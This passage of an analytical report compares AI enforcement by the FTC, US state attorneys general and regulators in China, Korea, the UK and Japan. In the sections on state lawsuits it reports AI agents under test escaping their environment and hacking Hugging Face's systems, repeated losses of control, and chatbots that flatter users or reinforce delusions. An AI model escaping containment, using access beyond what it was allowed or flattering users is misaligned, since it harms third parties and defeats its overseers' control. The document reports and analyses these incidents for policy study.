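The law firm Hogan Lovells read the Rytr reversal as a sign that the FTC would want evidence of consumer harm before using its unfairness power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The cases in the table allow a rough test of whether enforcement has declined more generally. It leaves out Everalbum, which dates from the first Trump administration.

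| | Biden, January 2021 to January 2025 | Trump, January 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases announced | 16 | 4 |
| Cases per year | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| False claims about AI | 10 | 3 |
| Improper use of data | 4 | 1 |
| Harm from an AI system's output | 2 | 0 |
| Orders to delete models or algorithms | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed payments | $30.7 million | $0.98 million |

The rate of new cases fell by a third, or by almost three-quarters compared with the Biden administration's last year, which accounts for ten of its 16 cases. The sources are also biased towards the earlier period, because the outgoing leadership compiled the January 2025 list to show its achievements and the new leadership has published nothing equivalent.

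The current administration can claim eight cases instead of four if cases are counted by when they ended rather than when they began. The additional four are cases it inherited and finished, against accessiBe, FBA Machine, Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders. It could have let these lapse, and it obtained permanent bans in three of them.

Republican commissioners had supported this part of the agency's work from the start. The votes to bring the DoNotPay case and the three online-store cases in the sweep were all 5–0, and Ferguson and Holyoak dissented only in the Rytr case. The FTC has therefore retreated most clearly from holding companies responsible for what their AI systems produce and from ordering them to delete models. That conclusion rests on very few cases, since the Biden-era FTC brought only two about harmful output in four years.

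In July 2026 the FTC also began to use Section 5 for a new purpose, proposing for public comment a policy statement on AI companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons (FTC 2026). The agency suggested that Colorado's AI act pushes companies to do this, and argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. The proposal is guidance, not an enforcement action, but a company could face one authority that penalises it for ignoring a state AI law and another that objects to how it complies.

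The October 2026 investigation goes further than the Biden-era cases in its choice of targets, because none of those 21 cases was against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If it leads to a complaint, it will be hard to argue that federal enforcement has retreated overall. If it ends like the 2023 investigation of OpenAI, the FTC will have issued demands to two more companies but imposed no new sanctions.

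## State attorneys general and state AI laws

By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, while the FTC had only demanded documents and testimony from the company. The lawsuits rely mainly on general consumer-protection laws, and as far as public accounts show, none relies on a statute written for AI. These consumer-protection laws resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but in most states they let the attorney general seek civil penalties for a first violation.

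### How much of their work concerns AI

AI activity in Troutman's dataset has grown steadily, with 9 entries in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. Only one of the 36 AI entries dates from before 2024.

| Period | All activities | AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 65 | 9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 99 | 14 | 14% |
| January–April 2026 | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| January–April 2026, investigations and actions only | 27 | 4 | 15% |

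AI's share of the total doubles in 2026 only if guidance, policy statements and industry sweeps are counted. The last row, which leaves them out, is not strictly comparable with the first two, because the totals for 2024 and 2025 also include some guidance. Still, attorneys general appear to have begun publishing much more about AI in early 2026 without devoting a larger share of their cases to it. None of the four AI cases from those months has a recorded payment.

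Bernstein and Frascella found that algorithms and automated systems accounted for only 2.7 percent of individual cases in their 2020 to 2024 data, or 2.5 percent if each participating state is counted separately. They also found that attorneys general often kept relying on general consumer-protection law even as states adopted new privacy statutes.

Both datasets end before the lawsuits against OpenAI, so they miss the most important state cases so far.

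### Two settlements and many letters

In September 2024, Texas reached the first well-known settlement over generative AI, with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The attorney general investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

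In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for discrimination. The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to test its models and set up written controls.

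Colorado had passed a law against this kind of algorithmic discrimination the year before, but its main duties had not yet taken effect. Massachusetts had no such law but had made a company pay under its consumer-protection and fair-lending rules. A count of AI statutes would still have ranked Colorado ahead of Massachusetts.

Letters from attorneys general far outnumber their settlements. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) describes a letter warning OpenAI's board after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. The letter carried unusual weight because the two states were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and could have opposed it under charity law. They let the plan go ahead the following month, after OpenAI made commitments about safety oversight.

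In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a reply by mid-January. It is unclear how many companies agreed.

A letter can also be the first step towards a lawsuit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation. Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for not checking that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. Ten weeks later, Iowa and seven other states sued the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model involved as "released", although OpenAI was still testing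 it. That distinction will matter in court because consumer law mostly concerns products that people can buy.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida argued the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Florida's attorney general has also accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. In September, the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, which would cost the company far more than any likely fine.

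On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the states' arguments under consumer-protection law:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store ratings.
- It hid design features that make users dependent, such as a chatbot that acts like a person and tells users what they want to hear.
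- It unfairly sold a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

Deception is probably easier to prove than unfairness, as in the FTC's cases. For the product design claims, a state has to show that features many users enjoy caused them substantial injury.

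Some states added other laws. Arkansas cited negligence, defective design and a statute on children's online privacy. Montana used its general privacy law, which restricts features designed to keep minors online longer. Iowa cited harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has specified safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company responded by pointing to its parental controls and to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it introduced in August. OpenAI also said it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

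Filing separately lets each attorney general argue before a local jury, and it gives the states more chances to win. If each had a 20 percent chance and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one victory would be

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83 percent.

The eight cases share much of their evidence, including chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, so a ruling that this evidence is weak would hurt all of them. But OpenAI has to win every case to avoid an injunction, and one state's order could affect how it develops models for every state.

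California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two months after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms the community. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during testing and had missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. The company has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

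The complaint also provides some evidence about how well a state can investigate an AI developer. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing him and says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If Bonta is right, a subpoena in a dataset may have produced very little information, even in the state where the developer is headquartered.

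No court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of these cases.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, celebrities and therapists, went bankrupt in October 2026. Several states had been investigating it since a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and Kentucky had sued it in January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' investigation had found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. But the investigation had not led to a public sanction in about two years.

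American bankruptcy law lets a state continue an enforcement lawsuit against a bankrupt company, but to collect the penalty, the state has to claim a share of what is left, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The state might therefore win at every stage of the expected-penalty formula before payment and still receive almost nothing.

The attorneys general therefore focused on Character.AI's data. On 14 October, 40 of them filed a notice asking for protections in any sale. They observed that the company had restricted minors' use of some features voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions. A consent order before the bankruptcy might have made the restrictions harder to undo.

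In November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's planned asset sale outright. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum penalties for about 13,000 violations would equal the bid.

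The company also said it would not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. The states' objections may have contributed to that decision, although the company might have excluded the data anyway to make the sale easier. If the court approves these terms, the most valuable result of the states' work may be that the buyer does not receive children's chats, a result that would not appear in any total of fines.

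### Six AI statutes

The next table covers six prominent state AI laws. Utah's law requires some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Colorado's law covers discrimination in important decisions, and Texas's law bans a few harmful uses, such as systems designed to encourage suicide. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the safety of the most advanced models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

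| Law | Enacted | Applicable | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Cure period | Public sanctions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah AI Policy Act | March 2024 | May 2024 | state consumer-protection division | $2,500 per violation; $5,000 for breaching an order | none | none |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | postponed from February to June 2026 | attorney general | $20,000 per violation | none, but a possible defence for firms that find and fix breaches | none |
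| Texas AI governance act | June 2025 | January 2026 | attorney general | $200,000 per incurable violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days | none |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | attorney general | $1 million per violation | none | none |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | January 2026 | injured users, through lawsuits | damages of at least $1,000 per violation | none | none |
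| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | attorney general; financial services department for some breaches | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | none reported | not possible yet |

Colorado's row describes the 2024 act, with the start date that legislators set in August 2025. They took up the act again in 2026, so its terms and start date may have changed since then.

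"None" in the last column is weaker evidence for some laws than for others. A lawsuit against a major developer under SB 53 would be national news, but a small fine in Utah might attract no attention. SB 243 leaves enforcement mostly to private plaintiffs, whose lawsuits would not count as enforcement actions. A lack of public cases also does not mean that companies comply, as New York City's Local Law 144 showed.

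SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits false statements about whether they follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

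The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law. No public SB 53 case is known to have followed by early December. The allegation may have been wrong, since it depended on how to read OpenAI's framework, or the office may have dealt with it privately.

The summer's hacking incidents were much more serious, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, they did not trigger SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that hack another company for days without hurting anyone can fall outside that definition. After an advanced AI system escaped, Bonta had to turn to laws on unfair competition and nuisance instead of the state's advanced AI statute.

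### How a cure period works

Of the six laws, only Texas's has a general cure period. If the attorney general finds a violation, he has to notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, confirms this in writing with evidence, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

For violations that a company can easily fix, this reduces the expected penalty for a first offence almost to zero. Suppose a banned feature earns a company $100,000 a month and the attorney general notices it after 18 months. The company removes the feature, keeps $1.8 million and pays nothing beyond its legal costs. A higher maximum penalty would not change this, because the case ends before a court could impose one.

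Cure periods let an attorney general end a violation with a letter, which costs much less than a lawsuit and can work within two months, while a lawsuit can take years. They also protect small companies that misread a new law. They are more suitable for a missing notice than for a chatbot that has already encouraged someone to kill himself, and Texas accounts for that difference by setting much higher penalties for incurable violations.

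The main problem with counting enforcement is that notices usually stay private when the company fixes the violation, as also happens under state privacy laws. The first public case under the Texas act will probably involve a company that ignored a notice, disputed it or could not fix the violation. The table would look the same whether Texas sent 50 notices in 2026 or none. Publishing annual totals of notices sent and violations fixed would solve this without identifying any company.

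### Why attorneys general prefer older laws

The simplest reason is that general consumer-protection laws already applied when ChatGPT appeared, while five of the six AI statutes take effect in 2026 or later. The consumer-protection laws are also broader. An attorney general can use them to combine claims of false advertising, dangerous design and bad medical advice in one lawsuit, as Arizona did, while SB 53 covers only certain duties of large developers.

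Older laws can also produce larger penalties. The maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, against $1 million under SB 53, so the older law allows a larger total once there are more than

$1,000,000 / $2,500 = 400 violations.

If a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation, a popular chatbot could pass that number within minutes. Judges have a lot of discretion over the count and the amount, so the total would probably be far below the theoretical maximum. But even a small chance of a penalty near that maximum gives the state more leverage in settlement talks than a $1 million cap would.

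Judges also know the older laws well and can draw on decades of decisions about what counts as deceptive, but nobody knows how a court will interpret "catastrophic risk" in a statute that has never produced a case. An attorney general who loses the first case under a new law may make it harder for anyone to enforce.

Bernstein and Frascella make the opposite argument for privacy law. Fitting a privacy violation into a general consumer-protection statute takes a lot of work, and they expect specific rules to make violations easier to prove. This should apply to AI too when the duty is simple. It is easier to show that a developer failed to report an incident within 72 hours, as the RAISE Act requires, than that its whole approach to safety was unfair.

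The new statutes could also make the older laws more useful. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which gives attorneys general more statements to check against what the companies do. Bonta already alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure. In such a case, the AI statute would help produce the evidence, but a dataset that records only the legal claims would count the case only under the consumer-protection law.

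Florida's attorney general wants new legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. This suggests that he may fear losing, or winning too little, under existing law, although it is also a popular position for an elected official to take.

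### New York's AI unit

New York is preparing to enforce its AI statute, the RAISE Act, which does not yet apply. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced ASSET, a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. The unit will lead enforcement of the act, help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, and provide technical expertise for the office's other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

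EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that large developers must register by 1 January 2027 with a separate office in the Department of Financial Services, which receives incident reports and can impose some penalties itself. Attorney General James can sue over missing reports and materially false statements. Developers also pay assessments that fund the oversight, so its budget depends less on legislators' yearly decisions.

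This arrangement solves two problems that weakened Local Law 144. The state will have a list of the large developers it regulates, and it will receive reports from them instead of waiting for the public to complain. Researchers can also use the list as the denominator for an enforcement rate. But the unit was still hiring in November, and neither article gives its budget or staff size. A unit with two lawyers would find it hard to evaluate even one frontier developer's reports.

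### Federal attempts to block state laws

The federal government may prevent states from enforcing some of these statutes. President Trump's 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so states can keep enforcing these laws until a court or Congress stops them. StateScoop therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as "banning states from enforcing" their AI laws.

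Congress could pre-empt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A newer proposal, the Great American AI Act, would also pre-empt state laws and would authorize $100 million a year for a federal centre on AI standards. It was still a discussion draft in November 2026, according to StateScoop.

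Even an unsuccessful attempt at federal pre-emption could reduce enforcement. An attorney general with a limited budget has less reason to spend three years on a case if Congress might override the underlying law before it ends. General consumer-protection laws are safer, because proposals for pre-emption tend to leave them alone. The proposed 2025 moratorium, for example, made exceptions for laws that treat AI like other products. Pre-emption could therefore remove a large share of the statutes in a count of AI laws without ending any of the known lawsuits against OpenAI.

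### Are the lawsuits political?

Most state attorneys general are elected, and many later run for governor or the Senate. Suing a famous AI company brings publicity even if the lawsuit fails. The eight states sued OpenAI 20 days before the November 2026 elections. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, as do all 15 states that demanded answers in August, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

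The party pattern is weaker in the wider record. Arizona's attorney general and Bonta, who sued after the election, are both Democrats. The coalitions in the Character.AI bankruptcy were bipartisan and several times larger. These facts count against a purely partisan explanation, but they are consistent with attorneys general of both parties wanting publicity.

OpenAI's complaint that states are singling it out has some merit. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face attack, and neither is known to face a state lawsuit over them. The FTC sent its October demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents, and most of the October claims concern ChatGPT, which has far more users than its competitors. An attorney general concerned only with preventing harm might also start with OpenAI.

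A lawsuit can be both political and justified, so the motives matter less than the results. The earlier cases against Meta are the best available comparison. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company over harm to children. The lawsuits must have brought them publicity, but Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta has agreed to an $18 billion settlement. (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says this approach won $942 million from Meta, probably because it refers to different cases.)

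The first useful evidence will be the rulings on whether the cases against OpenAI can proceed to trial. The objection will look stronger if judges in several states dismiss most of the claims, or if attorneys general stop pursuing the cases now that the elections are over or accept small payments without binding changes to ChatGPT. It would look weaker if courts ordered limits on testing, or if other developers with similar incidents faced similar cases. If the cases take as long as Meta's, most of this evidence will not be available until about 2029.

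## Comparing countries whose regulators work differently

European and American authorities mostly act against one named company at a time and usually produce a public document such as a complaint, a decision or a settlement. Regulators elsewhere often intervene through campaigns, recommendations or guidance, which leave a different kind of record or none. China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan are good tests of whether a single count of enforcement actions can cover such different systems.

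### China's campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, ran a three-month campaign against AI misuse in 2025 and a four-month one in 2026. According to China Daily (2025), the 2025 campaign dealt first with illegal AI applications and poorly labelled content, and then with impersonation, rumours and pornography. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that in the 2026 campaign the CAC also checked whether companies had registered their large models and set up safety reviews.

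The 2025 figures in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*. The 2026 figures come from two official Xinhua notices, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) for the first phase and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) for the second.

| Phase | Results published | Websites, apps and AI agents | Items of content removed | Accounts |
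|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 20 June | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first | 6 July | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026, second | 2 September | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

The first phase of 2026 also removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale and nine open-source datasets from circulation.

Both campaigns began around 30 April, so the first phases are roughly comparable. The CAC dealt with about three times as many products and nearly five times as many items per day in 2026 as in 2025. Companies may have broken the rules more often, officials may have worked harder, or the growth may reflect the increase in AI content people were posting.

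Eight days before the national results for 2025 came out, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported more than 820,000 posts, 1,400 accounts and 2,700 AI agents for Shanghai alone, or about 85 percent of the national total for content and 77 percent for products. Shanghai's regulator supervises large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, which have users all over China, so the figures may reflect where platforms have their offices more than where people break the rules. The city and the national office may also have counted differently.

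By February 2026, Chinese authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items under rules on labelling AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically written summary, puts the number of accounts at over 98,000 by May. The later figure may include the earlier one, so adding them could count the same accounts twice.

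### Why a removed post is not a small fine

No fixed ratio can convert these totals into fines, because they count different things. The CAC told platforms to clean up, and the platforms removed much of the content themselves. Most of the 5.61 million items were presumably posts by users, whereas a European fine on an AI developer can cover everything its product did over several years. If the Italian authority had counted every ChatGPT conversation it considered unlawful, its single case against OpenAI would also have produced a total in the millions.

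The notices rarely identify anyone. Xinhua's examples mask the names of accounts and AI products with asterisks, so a tracker that requires a named party would record none of these cases. Digital Policy Alert instead records the whole first phase of 2025 as one event under content moderation.

Severity also varies widely, from closing a hobbyist's account, which may do no harm, to removing a start-up's product from the app stores, which could put the company out of business. For AI products, the 2026 notices use a Chinese verb closer to "dealt with" than "removed", so some of the 14,000 products may have stayed available after corrections. The second notice reserves warnings, fines, removal and closure for services that refuse to correct a violation, which works much like a cure period in an American state law.

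Some of the violations would be legal elsewhere. Xinhua's first example is a group of accounts that used AI to make videos reworking classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, with new personalities for the characters and lurid plots. Britain has no rule against such videos, so a British regulator that removes none of them isn't enforcing its rules any less.

The CAC also publishes counts of more familiar enforcement actions. In 2025 it summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings, fined 521 operators and shut down 9,637 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). These totals cover online content, data security and personal information generally, as MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) shows, and the share that involves AI is unknown.

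Across China, there were about 11 talks for every operator fined. MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases* reports 259 talks and 15 companies penalised in the city of Changsha, or about 17 talks for every company penalised. Changsha looks a little more lenient than the country as a whole if "penalised" means fined, but much more lenient if it includes warnings. Counting only fines would miss most of what these offices do.

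China also has actions that would fit easily into a Western tracker. In May 2025, a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps that it said had collected personal data illegally, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan. The unit being counted still needs checking, because the title of OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, Cited for Illegal Data Collection* (2025) describes all 35 as AI chat apps, while its text describes 35 mobile apps that include AI chatbots.

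### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. This promise is a non-enforcement signal, because officials already have the power to fine. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

As written, Korea's act is one of the strongest outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only Korea and the EU had passed laws that define general-purpose AI, set a computing threshold, and require risk assessment and evaluation. Korea also banned advertisements with AI-generated expert endorsements in November 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026).

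Most of the enforcement has come from another body, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which uses privacy law. In 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, 103.3 million won (then about $93,000) over its use of people's private messages. In February 2025 it recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app, and the company stopped new downloads in Korea for about two months while it made changes. A count of fines would leave out the DeepSeek case, and a count of formal orders might too, although few sanctions in Europe have kept an AI product off the market for as long.

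### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates online services under the Online Safety Act. Schwab and colleagues counted 16 British instruments on general-purpose AI, more than for any other single country in their sample. These instruments contain 12 binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of the provisions places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

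This mattered in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. According to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026), Ofcom opened an investigation of the social network X but concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, Grok's developer, because the chatbot is not a service on which users share content with each other. The ICO then opened an inquiry under data protection law. Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos report that a parliamentary committee has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill.

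The ICO had fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million under the same law in 2022. A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

Japan, whose AI Promotion Act has no fines, is the hardest of the four to measure. Schwab and colleagues recorded 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none in binding law. Yet a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was the screening of telecoms suppliers on national-security grounds, where the ministry published guidance that did not name its target, but everyone knew who it was.

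Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI works through contracts. Suppliers fill in check sheets about testing, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. A company that refuses these terms loses the sale, but no authority has to open a case, so there is no enforcement action to count.

### When guidance works like law

This also happens outside Japan. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

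Schwab and colleagues conclude that an instrument's legal form is "an unreliable proxy" for the behaviour it produces, but their evidence is thin. They interviewed experts on only three of the twenty jurisdictions (Canada, Chile and Japan) and consulted others in writing. A single anonymous expert's impression that companies obey is also much weaker evidence than a sample of companies that did.

The Canadian interview suggests that guidance can fail too. The expert said the country's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. The difference seems to be leverage. The Emirati central bank can withdraw a licence and the Japanese government can buy from someone else, but Canada had little to withhold from an American developer that declined to sign. Chile fits this explanation less well, unless its companies expected the consumer agency to sue.

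Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset, which is based on legal documents, does not show whether companies file required incident reports, whether authorities act on those reports, or whether companies treat a weak-looking duty as binding. It records that 48 percent of the 144 public bodies they identified hold enforcement powers, but not whether those bodies have the staff, money or skill to use them. The researchers recommend fieldwork to fill these gaps.

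Provision counts also depend on how a document is divided, because the researchers generally created one record for each section. A country that spreads a duty over four sections can score higher than one that states it in a single sentence.

### Four rankings

The next table gives the most comparable figures available. The row on rules counts sets of binding rules written for AI: the four Chinese measures that Prabhakar and colleagues list, Korea's act and its enforcement decree, and Japan's act.

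| Measure | China | South Korea | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written for AI | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1, without fines |
| Formal actions | 521 operators fined in 2025, under all internet rules | at least 2 fines on AI companies | at least 1 fine on an AI company; investigations of X | no fines known |
| Best-known fine on an AI company | no amounts in the yearly figures | $93,000 | $9.4 million, contested | none |
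| AI products dealt with | about 16,400 in the 2026 campaign | at least 1 suspended | no total | none known |

China ranks first on rules and the United Kingdom last. China probably also ranks first on formal actions, with Japan last, though the Korean and British figures are minimums and the Chinese figure covers far more than AI. The United Kingdom ranks first on the size of a fine, at about a hundred times Korea's, and China is unranked for lack of data. China is far ahead of the other three countries on products.

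The first row also depends on which count is used. Stanford HAI's count of AI laws puts Korea first among the four and China far behind. In Schwab and colleagues' count of binding provisions, which excludes China, the United Kingdom has 12, Korea eight and Japan none. Depending on the count, China, Korea or the United Kingdom has the most AI rules of the four, or of those the study covers.

Broader indices do not resolve the disagreement. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries on their AI policies and practices, with Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom in the top five. Such an index may be a fair guide to a government's commitments, but these three countries have almost the same scores and very different enforcement records.

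### Adjustments that help

Dividing by population is the easiest correction, and it can reverse the ranking of two countries. China's 521 fined operators amount to about 0.4 per million people, compared with 6.6 per million for the 324 fines that Spain's data protection authority imposed in the same year. China's large totals therefore come partly from its size. The comparison doesn't show that Spain is stricter on AI, since the two authorities enforce different laws against different kinds of organisation.

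Dividing fines by the number of investigators measures something different from dividing them by the number of companies. Suppose one regulator has 10 investigators, supervises 1,000 companies and imposes 10 fines a year, while another has 100 investigators, supervises 200 companies and imposes 20 fines. The first imposes five times as many fines per investigator, but the second imposes ten times as many per company.

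| | Fines per investigator | Fines per company |
|---|---|---|
| Small regulator | 1.0 | 1% |
| Large regulator | 0.2 | 10% |

The small regulator is five times as productive, but a company under the large one is ten times as likely to pay a fine. A finance ministry deciding on budgets needs the left-hand column, while anyone estimating an expected penalty needs the right-hand one.

The denominator has to be the number of companies that the rule covers, which varies even between similar laws. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires the model to be state of the art and to meet a severity test. A developer whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore breach the EU's duties for such models but not Korea's, so it belongs only in the EU denominator.

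For bans and removals, a useful weight is the number of users affected multiplied by the number of days they lose the product. In an invented example, a regulator permanently removes 1,000 AI agents with 100 users each. Over the first year, that comes to

1,000 × 100 × 365 = 36.5 million user-days.

Another regulator suspends one app with a million users for 70 days, or 70 million user-days. It has affected one product instead of 1,000 but has caused almost twice as much disruption. This measure would put Korea's action against DeepSeek and China's removals on one scale if the authorities or app stores published user numbers. It would still need a separate estimate of what each lost user-day cost the developer.

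Fines can be weighted by the company's turnover in the country concerned, since $93,000 is a much heavier penalty for a small chatbot company than for Google. None of these adjustments can fix a count that uses the wrong unit. Dividing 5.61 million removed posts by China's population gives a precise figure for posts removed per person, but that figure can't be usefully compared with fines.

### Comparing the same case

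A better method is to follow one company's conduct through several countries. In March 2023, a fault exposed the data of ChatGPT users in both Italy and Korea. Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for failing to report in time that the data of 687 Korean users had leaked. Italy's fine was thousands of times larger, but a court annulled it, so as far as is known, only the Korean fine is still in force.

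Regulators in Italy and Korea both acted on DeepSeek, which gives another matched pair. Italy's regulator issued a formal order after the company denied that European law applied to it, while Korea's issued a recommendation, which the company accepted. A scale that ranks orders above recommendations would rate Italy's action as stronger, but the Korean regulator got the company's cooperation and could check its changes before downloads resumed.

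Regulators' responses to Grok allow a wider comparison. Sun describes how Brazil's data protection authority, prosecutors and consumer agency jointly sent X recommendations about sexual deepfakes, and concluded in February 2026 that X's corrections were insufficient. Turkey had gone further in July 2025, when a court blocked particular Grok outputs. Ofcom found that xAI was outside its powers. Because these regulators faced the same product with different powers, comparing their responses is closer to a fair test than comparing national totals of enforcement actions.

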